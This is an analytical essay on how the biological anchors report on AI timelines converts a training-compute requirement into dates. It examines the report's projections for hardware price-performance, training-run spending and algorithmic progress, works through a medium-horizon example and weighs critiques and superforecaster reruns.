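# Affordability projections in the biological anchors report: hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending

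## How the report turns a compute requirement into a date

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wrote most of it between May 2019 and July 2020 and released it that September with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She set out to estimate the year in which an AI project could first obtain enough computation to train a transformative model. She defines transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), she quantified this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

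Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could pay for that much. Most of the report's two hundred-odd pages concern the first question. She spent far less time on the projections that convert the amount of computation into a date, although the date depends on them just as directly.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The notation 3e34 means a 3 followed by 34 zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

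Cotra estimated the requirement from six biological analogies, which she called anchors, because nobody could measure it directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, listed their median values in a 2022 summary. The lifetime anchor equates training with the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, and comes to about 1e28 FLOP after adjustments. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all ancestral nervous systems since the first neurons, about 1e41 FLOP. Three neural network anchors start from a model somewhat larger than the brain and use scaling trends to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in the "horizon", the time a model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well, which ranges from a second to decades. Their medians are 1e32 FLOP for short horizons, 3e34 for medium and 1e37 for long. The genome anchor, at about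 1e33, assumes a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low. She told Filan that the combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### The affordability rule

Three projections turn this distribution into dates. *FLOP per dollar* is how much training computation a dollar buys, given that chips never run at full capacity. *Willingness to spend* is the most that any project would pay for the computation in one training run, excluding salaries and preliminary experiments. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as researchers find more efficient methods. A tenfold algorithmic gain means that the requirement has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

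A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year t in which

FLOP per dollar(t) × willingness to spend(t) ≥ 2020 training requirement ÷ algorithmic gain(t)

The left side is the physical compute of the largest run that anyone would pay for. The right side is the compute a transformative model would need by then. Multiplying both sides by the algorithmic gain gives an equivalent condition that later writers often prefer, in which the model is affordable once *effective compute* (physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year) reaches the 2020 requirement.

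Cotra gave each projection the same shape. A quantity grows at a steady exponential rate and then levels off at a ceiling. She began the curves in 2025 because, as Epoch AI explains, she expected a rapid scale-up of training runs between 2020 and 2025 and slower growth afterwards. Her inputs for hardware and spending were these, in 2020 dollars:

| Input | Value in 2025 | Trend | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
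| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 | Price of computation halves every 2.5 years | 1e24 |
| Willingness to spend | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year |

The price trend is a compromise between older and newer records of chip prices, and the budget trend comes from what AI companies could plausibly raise by 2040. For algorithms, Cotra set a separate halving time and ceiling for each anchor, reasoning that a problem that already takes little compute to solve leaves less room for improvement.

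The report gives the physical compute that the largest budget can buy as a single number for each year, and the compute requirement as a probability distribution. The probability that a transformative model is affordable in 2040, for example, is the share of the requirement distribution at or below the number for 2040. Repeating this for every year gives a rising curve, and the median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

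Cotra used affordability as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and she told Filan why the proxy could err in either direction. The need for data or training environments might delay a project after the computation became affordable, or a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone could train one general model. Filan raised the further problem that a project might be able to pay for the computation but still wait decades for it to finish. Cotra thought this less serious than it sounds, because developers can process training examples in very large parallel batches. With 100 million examples, a run might take only 1,000 sequential steps of 100,000 examples each. She was less sure that this would work for the anchors with the longest horizons, and she did not include the delay in the model.

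### A worked example

The median estimate for the medium-horizon anchor is a good test case because this anchor carried the most weight (30%) and sits near the middle of the range. Its 2020 training requirement is 3e34 FLOP. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve this requirement every 2 years until it had fallen by a factor of 1,000. The calculation below is simplified hand arithmetic on her inputs, not an output of her model. It assumes that each trend stops abruptly at its ceiling, uses $21 trillion as the 2020 GDP of the United States, the largest economy, and starts counting algorithmic progress in 2025.

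In 2025 a billion dollars buys 1e9 × 4e17 = 4e26 FLOP. The requirement is 75 million times larger, so the training run would cost $75 quadrillion at 2025 prices, about 3,000 times the annual output of the United States. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks even higher, at roughly a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time.

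The gap then closes from three sides.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Physical compute (FLOP) | Requirement (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0e17 | $1 billion | 4.0e26 | 3.0e34 | 75 million times |
| 2030 | 1.6e18 | $5.7 billion | 9.1e27 | 5.3e33 | 590,000 times |
| 2035 | 6.4e18 | $32 billion | 2.0e29 | 9.4e32 | 4,600 times |
| 2040 | 2.6e19 | $181 billion | 4.6e30 | 1.7e32 | 36 times |
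| 2042 | 4.5e19 | $362 billion | 1.6e31 | 8.3e31 | 5 times |
| 2044 | 7.8e19 | $427 billion | 3.3e31 | 4.1e31 | 1.3 times |
| 2045 | 1.0e20 | $440 billion | 4.5e31 | 3.0e31 | none |

Counting doublings is a quick way to check the result. A factor of 75 million is about 26.2 doublings. Hardware contributes 0.4 of a doubling a year (one every 2.5 years), and spending and algorithms contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 1.4 a year. By 2042, these add up to about 24.3 doublings, and the budget reaches 1% of GDP, a little over $400 billion. Spending then grows only as fast as the economy, so the combined rate drops to about 0.94 doublings a year. The remaining 1.9 doublings take two more years, so the model becomes affordable around 2044. Counting algorithmic progress from 2020 instead makes the date less than a year earlier, because the gain then reaches its thousandfold limit around 2040.

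By the crossing date, hardware has improved by a factor of about 210, budgets have grown by a factor of about 430 and algorithms have cut the requirement by a factor of about 800, so none of the three dominates. The hardware ceiling does not affect the date, because FLOP per dollar would not reach that ceiling, 1e24, until the late 2070s.

The spending and algorithm ceilings matter much more, and they make the date respond unevenly to the requirement. If the 2020 requirement were ten times smaller, it would become affordable in about 2041, three years before the 2044 date. If it were ten times larger, it would become affordable in about 2051, seven years after that date, because spending and algorithms would have reached their limits by then and nearly all further gains would come from falling hardware prices. Cotra's own curves level off gradually, so in the years before the limit they run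 somewhat below curves that stop abruptly at the ceiling. In her model, the original requirement would therefore become affordable somewhat later than 2044.

### The headline dates

With all six anchors combined, Cotra's best-guess inputs give a probability of about 8% that a transformative model is affordable by 2030 and about 78% by 2100. Epoch AI gives the 2050 figure as 47%, and Rose Hadshar gives it as 46% in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the method had. She also adopted 2050 as her median for transformative AI itself, because she judged that the reasons to expect it earlier and the reasons to expect it later roughly cancelled out. She did not think they cancelled out for every period, and Karnofsky notes that the report describes its estimates as probably too aggressive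 for the next few years and too conservative beyond about fifty, so the estimates are useful mainly for the years in between.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040, with a 35% probability by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so mostly because she lowered the compute requirement. When she wrote the report, she had pictured a transformative model as one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers, since systems that speed up AI research would soon produce the systems that automate science. In her stylised example, if the field needs ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist, automated AI developers who make the field ten times faster would cut that to about one year.

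This lower bar also shortens the training horizon. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model might need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which would require training on tasks that each last hours or longer. A model that writes and tests machine-learning code does not need this ability, at least at first. She therefore put significant weight on a compute requirement not far above that of a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain.

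Both changes reduce the 2020 training requirement in the rule above without changing the three projections. In the worked example, cutting the medium-horizon requirement a hundredfold moves its date from 2044 to about 2039. On the affordability side, Cotra also raised her starting figure for FLOP per dollar and allowed that profitable AI could draw in more research money than the old trends implied. She ranked these adjustments as less important than the lower bar and the shorter horizons.

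### Point estimates

The distribution over dates accounts for uncertainty in the training requirement but not in the three projections, as Matthew Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). Each projection is a single best guess, or in the case of algorithms a single best guess per anchor. For example, the model has the price of computation halving every 2.5 years in every scenario, so any doubt about that figure is not reflected in the final curve. The 47% probability by 2050 is therefore conditional on three rough extrapolations being exactly right. Some readers nevertheless took the distribution for a full statement of uncertainty, and Karnofsky described the report as modelling uncertainty in all of its parameters.

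Barnett thought that honest ranges for these inputs would make the report's range of dates much wider. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, which would make the dates later. Before 2020 he had put transformative AI very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he did not think the report gave him much reason to narrow that range. Marius Hobbhahn, unlike Barnett, argued for earlier dates in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), but he made the same complaint about the halving times for compute prices and for algorithms. He wanted distributions that could change over time. The model lacked them, so he added the extra uncertainty by hand after running it.

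Cotra had conceded a good deal of this in advance. She called the affordability figures "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the anchors, expected many readers to know more about them than she did, and supplied a template spreadsheet in which anyone could enter other numbers. She also ran a conservative and an aggressive variant of the model. The conservative one, for instance, has the most expensive run of 2025 costing $300 million instead of $1 billion. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022) sets the three versions side by side:

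| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The variants are a partial answer to Barnett because they show that defensible inputs can move the median by decades. But a commenter on the red-teaming post was right that the range is not a formal confidence interval. Cotra attached no probability to either variant, so a reader cannot tell how much weight to give the year 2090. The variants also leave the best-guess curve as narrow as before.

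Another reply accepts the objection but questions what follows from it. A commenter on Barnett's post observed that uncertainty about the inputs thickens both tails of the distribution. If prices might fall more slowly than Cotra assumed, they might also fall faster, so the chance of transformative AI by 2030 should rise along with the chance of a very late date. In the worked example's baseline, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable about 2044. That date moves to about 2041 if hardware, spending and algorithms all improve a quarter faster, and to about 2050 if they all improve a quarter more slowly. Equal uncertainty in both directions therefore stretches the distribution further to the right than to the left, but it still adds to both ends, so it is no reason to be less concerned about the near term.

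Barnett's point about the width of the distribution is correct in principle, but errors of this size would widen the curve only modestly. Being wrong by a quarter about all three rates shifts effective compute in 2044 by about two orders of magnitude, while the training requirement already spans 22. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the uncertainties here are independent and those 22 orders cover about four standard deviations, adding an uncertainty with a standard deviation of two orders widens the total by less than a tenth. The effect is even smaller for 2030 because errors in a growth rate take time to build up.

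Larger errors matter more, and informed people disagreed with Cotra by far more than a quarter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk that included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. About thirty of them answered questions that correspond roughly to Cotra's affordability inputs. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model without changing its training requirement. With the superforecasters' median answers, the model's median moved back about forty years, from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%. Their most aggressive answers gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative ones put it beyond 2100. The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly, and the superforecasters did not endorse her framework. When asked directly, they put the probability of transformative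 AI by 2070 under 4%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) suggests a drawback of using a single guess for each projection. In Cotra's sensitivity checks, dates as early as the ones forecasters now treat as central had a probability of less than 10%. If the three projections had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown which of them affected the answer most, and so which deserved more of the research time that went into the anchors. In Hadshar's reruns, most of the difference came from the doubling time of spending, which mattered most, and the halving time of the price of computation, both inputs in the first table.

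## Hardware prices: how much computation a dollar buys

Cotra's hardware projection starts from the price of renting one V100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI developers used widely before 2020. Nvidia rates the chip at about 1.25e14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A chip spends much of a training run waiting for data, so Cotra assumed that developers would get about a third of the rated speed, or roughly 4e13 FLOP per second (1.5e17 per hour). Her starting value for 2020 was 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which corresponds to a rent of about $1.50 an hour. Halving the price twice by 2025 gives 4e17 FLOP per dollar, where her curve begins.

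### Why prices halve every 2.5 years

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name for growth in the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Cotra took that amount to have doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but from 2008 to 2018 it doubled only every three to four years. Her projected doubling time of 2.5 years is a judgement about how much weight each period deserves.

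She thought the recent data, which showed slower growth, were more informative because they probably reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the fast growth had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, so she didn't think it made sense to extrapolate from ten slow years to the next fifty. A technical adviser also told her that the A100, which replaced Nvidia's V100 in 2020, was a large enough improvement to fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

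The long-run record supports Cotra's chosen rate better than Moore's law does. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that FLOP per second per dollar has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since the 1940s, doubling every 2.3 years. Growth was much faster in the quarter-century before 2015, with a doubling about every 1.2 years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* then reports that the cheapest hardware improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, doubling every three to five. Cotra's rate therefore requires progress to recover from one slow decade only to roughly the average of the previous seven.

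She also sketched where the gains might come from. Lennart Heim, who studies computing hardware and AI policy, summarises her sketch in *Transformative AI and Compute*. It multiplies five factors to reach a 144-fold improvement over about twenty years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with lower-precision arithmetic and faster communication | 6 |
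| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Buyers keep each chip longer before it becomes obsolete | 2 |
| Economies of scale and more intense optimisation | 2 |

The last three factors would make chips cheaper without making them faster, and two of them depend on technical progress slowing down. When a chip design stays competitive for six years instead of two, the manufacturer can recover its research costs from more sales and the buyer gets more use from each purchase. These savings would partly offset the effect of slower technical progress on how much computation a dollar buys.

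Still, a 144-fold improvement in twenty years means doubling every 2.8 years, while halving the price every 2.5 years requires a 256-fold improvement. Other technologies would have to supply the difference, and a much larger share of the progress after that. Cotra listed optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, quantum computing and reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. None of them was close to replacing ordinary chips. Hadshar notes that Cotra considered her hardware numbers the least robust in the report and had less confidence in those for the years after 2040.

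The ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar limits this later period. Without it, thirty halvings between 2025 and 2100 would cut prices a billionfold, and a dollar would buy 4e26 FLOP. Heim describes the ceiling as allowing about six more orders of magnitude of progress, half as many as in the previous sixty years. The ceiling matters mainly for the anchors that require the most computation. In 2100, 1% of American GDP would be about $2.2 trillion, enough for about 2e36 FLOP at the ceiling price. The evolution anchor requires 1e41, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference of nearly five orders of magnitude. Where hardware progress will run out is an open question, and Cotra told Filan she would welcome a study of it.

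### The case for slower progress

Barnett expected the price of computation to keep halving every three to four years, or the decline to slow further as chips approach physical limits. He found Cotra's appeal to the older trend weak and the evidence from a single new chip weaker still. In the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor no longer let it run faster at the same power density (the end of "Dennard scaling"), which removed an important source of speed. The growth of the world's largest supercomputers had also slowed. He gave about a 20% chance that price declines would robustly speed up over the next twenty years and hold that pace for another thirty, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

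That 80% applies to a fifty-year forecast. The medium-horizon example needs only about twenty years of progress, so prices could stall in 2050 and prove Barnett right without changing the example's date. His estimate also assumes that prices had recently been halving every three to four years. He cited 3.5 years from the Median Group, a small research group. But Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) gives that group's 2018 estimate as 1.5 years and reports that the group had corrected errors in its work.

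A commenter on Barnett's post, who works close to the chip industry, raised a different problem, the rising cost of chip factories. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, a regularity known as Rock's law, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, opened a $17 billion factory in 2020. At these rates, a single factory would cost the world's entire output by about 2080. The commenter calculated that if chipmakers had to hold their spending to a constant share of the economy, progress might slow about sixfold, and a doubling time of 3.5 years would become about 20.

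Another reader replied that new factories also produce far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and that manufacturers could build smaller plants once the largest became unaffordable. The first commenter answered that factories are hard to scale down. A modern plant may have only ten of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, their maker, sold just 42 in 2021, at about €150 million each. A machine with a weaker laser would produce no usable light. Stacking transistors in layers does not avoid the cost, because each layer needs its own passes through the machines and each pass adds a risk of defects.

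Rock's law is a good reason to distrust the curve in the second half of the century, but a weaker objection to a date in the 2040s. If the cost of a factory starts at $17 billion and doubles every four years, it reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2044, which would be around 0.7% of world output. The commenter also cited a slower estimate of 13% a year for 2001 to 2014, which would put the cost closer to $350 billion. Both sums are enormous, but in Cotra's model a single AI project would by then spend more than $400 billion on one training run.

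The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law continues. This is largely right for the middle and upper anchors. If prices in the worked example stayed at their 2025 level, the medium-horizon run would still cost $75 trillion after the full thousandfold algorithmic gain, and 1% of American GDP would not reach that sum until about 2220. Barnett similarly argued that Karnofsky's claim that even extreme compute milestones will probably become affordable this century rests mainly on the assumed fall in prices. The lifetime anchor is an exception, because a run would cost $25 billion at 2025 prices, and Cotra's spending trend alone would cover that by about 2034.

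Nostalgebraist's objection overstates how much Cotra's forecast depends on Moore's law in the strict sense. Denser and more efficient transistors contribute only a factor of 3 to Cotra's overall factor of 144. She assumes that computation will keep getting exponentially cheaper by some means, which is easier to believe than a prediction about transistors but harder to check in advance.

### Computation for AI and computation in general

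In another reply to Barnett, a commenter suggested that he had used the wrong price, because specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic could make computation for large training runs cheaper much faster than computation in general, perhaps for ten years. Heim makes a similar argument, using a distinction from the economists Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. Applications with enough demand and a uniform enough workload move to a "fast lane" of dedicated chips, while everything else stays in a slow lane of general-purpose processors. Bitcoin miners, for instance, can no longer compete without dedicated chips. AI workloads vary more than Bitcoin mining and change as researchers invent new architectures, so Heim does not assume that AI chips will become equally specialised.

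Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measures how much this specialisation had already sped up chips. Computers traditionally store numbers in 32 bits, but neural networks can work with less precise ones. On average, chips ran about 8 times faster with dedicated 16-bit matrix units than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times faster with 8-bit integers. At the usual pace of improvement, an eightfold gain takes about seven years.

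Developers can make this switch only a few times, because going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 soon leaves too little precision for training. Memory bandwidth may also limit chips' performance. Epoch AI found that the rate at which AI chips can move data to and from memory doubled only about every four years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Unless engineers find ways around this, chips will spend more of their time waiting for data, and real FLOP per dollar will grow more slowly than the specifications suggest.

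A few people expected hardware prices to fall much faster than Cotra did. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve to data reaching back through the twentieth century. On that curve, the doubling time of price-performance keeps shrinking, to about 0.93 years by 2023. If price-performance kept doubling at that rate, with no further acceleration, the medium-horizon date would move earlier, to about 2038. Data on GPUs alone do not support such a fast rate.

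In 2022, Cotra concluded that her 2020 estimate of computation per dollar was too low. Hadshar lists three corrections. The A100 was already available in 2020 and was two to three times as powerful as the V100, large companies paid a third to half of the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Cotra therefore multiplied her 2020 value by 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, raising it nearly tenfold. She kept the 2.5-year halving time because she thought prices had roughly followed it. The 2025 value is then about 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar.

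### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's 2022 study supports her on the rate. It covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and divides each chip's rated 32-bit speed by its price:

| GPUs | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Those common in machine learning (26) | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best value in each month (57) | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

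Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible. The faster rate for machine-learning GPUs may partly reflect laboratories choosing better chips over time, which is not technical progress. The 2023 study, which covered newer chips, found doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning hardware and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

Barnett had argued that prices would have to fall faster to meet Cotra's forecast. According to these figures, they only had to keep falling at the same rate. The best evidence left for his view is the doubling time of 2.95 years for the best-value chips, whose interval extends to 3.5. Epoch AI also shows why earlier estimates differed so much. A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 for 16-bit and 1.8 for a 16-bit operation that combines multiplication and addition. Epoch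 AI distrusted the 1.8-year figure because it came from only nine data points.

The level is harder to check than the rate. A suitable test is the H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, which performs about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 40% utilisation and an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a dollar buys

1e15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2 ≈ 7e17 FLOP

This is almost twice Cotra's original figure for 2025 and about a fifth of her revised one. The original forecast would be correct at a rent of $3.60 an hour, and the revised one at 38 cents. Her figures are in 2020 dollars, and adjusting for inflation raises the result to about 9e17, which does not change the comparison much.

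Other ways of counting change the result. The next table uses the same chip and the same 40% utilisation, with an assumed purchase price of $30,000 where the developer buys the chip. It leaves out electricity and networking.

| Method | Cost per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, 16-bit | $2.00 | 7.2e17 |
| Buy and spread the price over two years, 16-bit | $1.71 | 8.4e17 |
| Buy and spread the price over four years, 16-bit | $0.86 | 1.7e18 |
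| Buy and charge everything to one 100-day run, 16-bit | $12.50 | 1.2e17 |
| Rent, 32-bit | $2.00 | 4.8e16 |
| Rent, 8-bit | $2.00 | 1.4e18 |

Rent includes the cloud provider's profit, which Epoch AI puts at 40% in its estimates. Companies that own their chips avoid it, and Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns of a large gap between what technology companies pay internally and what their customers pay. Google, for example, may pay less per hour for its own chips, but it first had to develop several generations of them. *Report on Frontier Model Training* instead counts the full purchase price of the hardware as part of a model's cost, on the grounds that a company must spend that money before the model can exist. This is a reasonable measure of the capital a developer has to raise, but it overstates the cost for Cotra's purposes, because the chips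 can later train other models.

The V100 calculation gives 1e17 FLOP per dollar only with 16-bit arithmetic and a rental price, so the first row is the fairest test of her original forecast. By that test, the forecast was too low by about a factor of two, and Astral Codex Ten was right to call it "pretty close". The revised forecast looks too high. It assumes bulk discounts, so computation per dollar at public rental prices should be lower. But even without the discount, the forecast is 1.5e18 FLOP per dollar, about twice what an H100 delivers when rented at $2 an hour. An H100 comes near 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar only if its owner keeps it for four years and trains entirely in 8-bit arithmetic. Newer chips may narrow the gap.

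In 2023 Hadshar judged that hardware had already overtaken the revised forecast, based on an Epoch AI estimate of the best price-performance on the market. Epoch AI's highest figure that year was 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar, for the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card from AMD. That figure is based on the card running at its full rated speed for two years, whereas Cotra's allows for idle time. At 40% utilisation the card gives 1.7e18 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI also cautions that some chips that are good value individually lack the connections or reliability that large clusters need.

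### How far the date moves

These disagreements have very unequal effects on the medium-horizon date. Each row below changes only the hardware inputs of the worked example:

| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Halving time | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|
| 4e17 (original) | 2.5 years (original) | 2044 |
| 4e17 | 2.07 years | 2043 |
| 4e17 | 2.95 years | 2047 |
| 4e17 | 3.5 years | 2050 |
| 4e17 | 4 years | 2053 |
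| 7.2e17 (H100 at $2 an hour) | 2.5 years | 2043 |
| 3.8e18 (revised) | 2.5 years | 2041 |
| 3.8e18 | 3.5 years | 2043 |

A nearly tenfold error in the starting value moves the date by three years. Adding one year to the halving time moves it by six, because the crossing then comes after the other two trends have leveled off. If Barnett were right about the rate and Cotra about her revised starting value, the two changes would roughly cancel. With the doubling times that Epoch AI measured, from 2.07 to 2.95 years, the date stays between 2043 and 2047. The commenter's twenty-year doubling time would push it past 2110.

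## Spending: the largest budget for one training run

If nobody ever paid more than $1 billion for a training run, the medium-horizon model in the worked example would become affordable in about 2065 instead of 2044. The earlier date depends on Cotra's assumption that budgets will rise rapidly to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until they reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

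### How Cotra derived the path

Cotra believed that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had the most expensive training run with published details. She estimated that the run used about 1.3e23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, and she guessed that companies had already completed unpublished runs two to eight times larger. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train, so published runs had already reached that range. To grow from that range to $1 billion by 2025, budgets would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of a company like Google. Hadshar records that she expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Enthusiasm for deep learning seemed strong enough that several companies would pay a few hundred million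 dollars for a run that produced promising research results but very little revenue.

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked what a company would pay if it had already completed a $1 billion training run and saw a chance of training a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for such a project. They would also grow if AI kept improving. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by 2040.

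Cotra expected the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

If spending grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, it doubles 6.6 times in 15 years, or once every 2.26 years. Cotra's text rounds this to "about two years", while Hadshar lists the model's input as 2.5. Hadshar explains that the two-year figure covers 2025 to 2040 and that the doubling time then lengthens as spending approaches the ceiling. But according to a note to the same comparison, 2.5 years is the rate at the start of the period, and Cotra agreed to treat it as the rate from 2025 onwards. The levelling-off therefore can't fully explain the discrepancy. In the worked example, a doubling time of 2.5 years moves the date by only one year, from 2044 to 2045.

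Cotra based her spending ceiling on two American megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost 3.6% over its four peak years. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the peaks at about 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP in a single year. Cotra thought a transformative model would be worth more than either project, so she allowed 1% of GDP a year for five years. If a fifth of that total pays for the final run, the run costs 1% of one year's GDP. She considered using world output instead but expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within a country.

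### The superforecasters' path

The superforecasters whose answers Hadshar put into Cotra's model expected far lower spending. They took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and also included 89 experts on existential risks. Participants worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. Hadshar matched three of the tournament's questions to Cotra's inputs.

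Respondents were first asked how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median answer for 2024, $35 million, replaced Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. Hadshar inferred the growth rate from the answers for 2024 and 2050, which imply that the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. The hardware inputs were derived in the same way from a second question, about the lowest price of computing power on a widely used processor. For a third question, respondents forecast how much more efficiently developers would train image classifiers by 2024 and 2030.

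| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4e17 (3.8e18 in 2022) | 7e17 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 or 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the right-hand column, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 3% that a transformative model is affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. The median date is about forty years later than Cotra's. The 2050 probability rose to 32% when Hadshar combined the superforecasters' most optimistic percentiles on all three questions, and fell to 7% with their most pessimistic. The experts' median answers gave much the same results as the superforecasters'. The experts' most aggressive answers gave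 51% by 2050, the only result from the tournament above Cotra's 46%.

In the worked example, as in Hadshar's reruns, spending makes the most difference. The superforecasters' hardware inputs alone move the example's date from 2044 to about 2051, while their spending inputs alone move it to about 2065. Their forecast of faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward by less than a year. All of these inputs together move it to about 2081.

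Many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor, whereas Cotra based her projection on what companies could afford. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Some suspected that companies had been spending for prestige. Those who expected higher spending cited competition between rich companies and the possibility of a government megaproject.

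The two sets of numbers are only loosely comparable. The hardware question concerned retail prices, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for chips designed for machine learning. Several forecasters also relied on an outdated table of chip prices. Image classification is a narrow task that researchers can optimise directly, so progress on it may be faster than progress towards a transformative model. Cotra's spending estimate was conditional on a company seeing a real prospect of transformative AI. The superforecasters thought transformative AI very unlikely by 2070, so they would naturally expect companies to spend little on it. Some of the forty-year delay therefore comes from their scepticism about AI, which enters the model as lower spending.

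Spending passed their median forecast for the end of 2024 about two years early. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost $40 million. The hardware forecast of 7e17 FLOP per dollar was more accurate, since it is almost exactly what an H100 delivers at $2 an hour.

### What developers have paid

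Cottier and colleagues studied 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each one, they estimated how much of the hardware's value the final training run used up, and added the cost of energy. By this measure, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at a similar rate, 2.6, but were about twice as high. The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, and those for models trained on GPUs could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

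At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, spending doubles every nine or ten months. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated a higher rate of 3.5 times a year.

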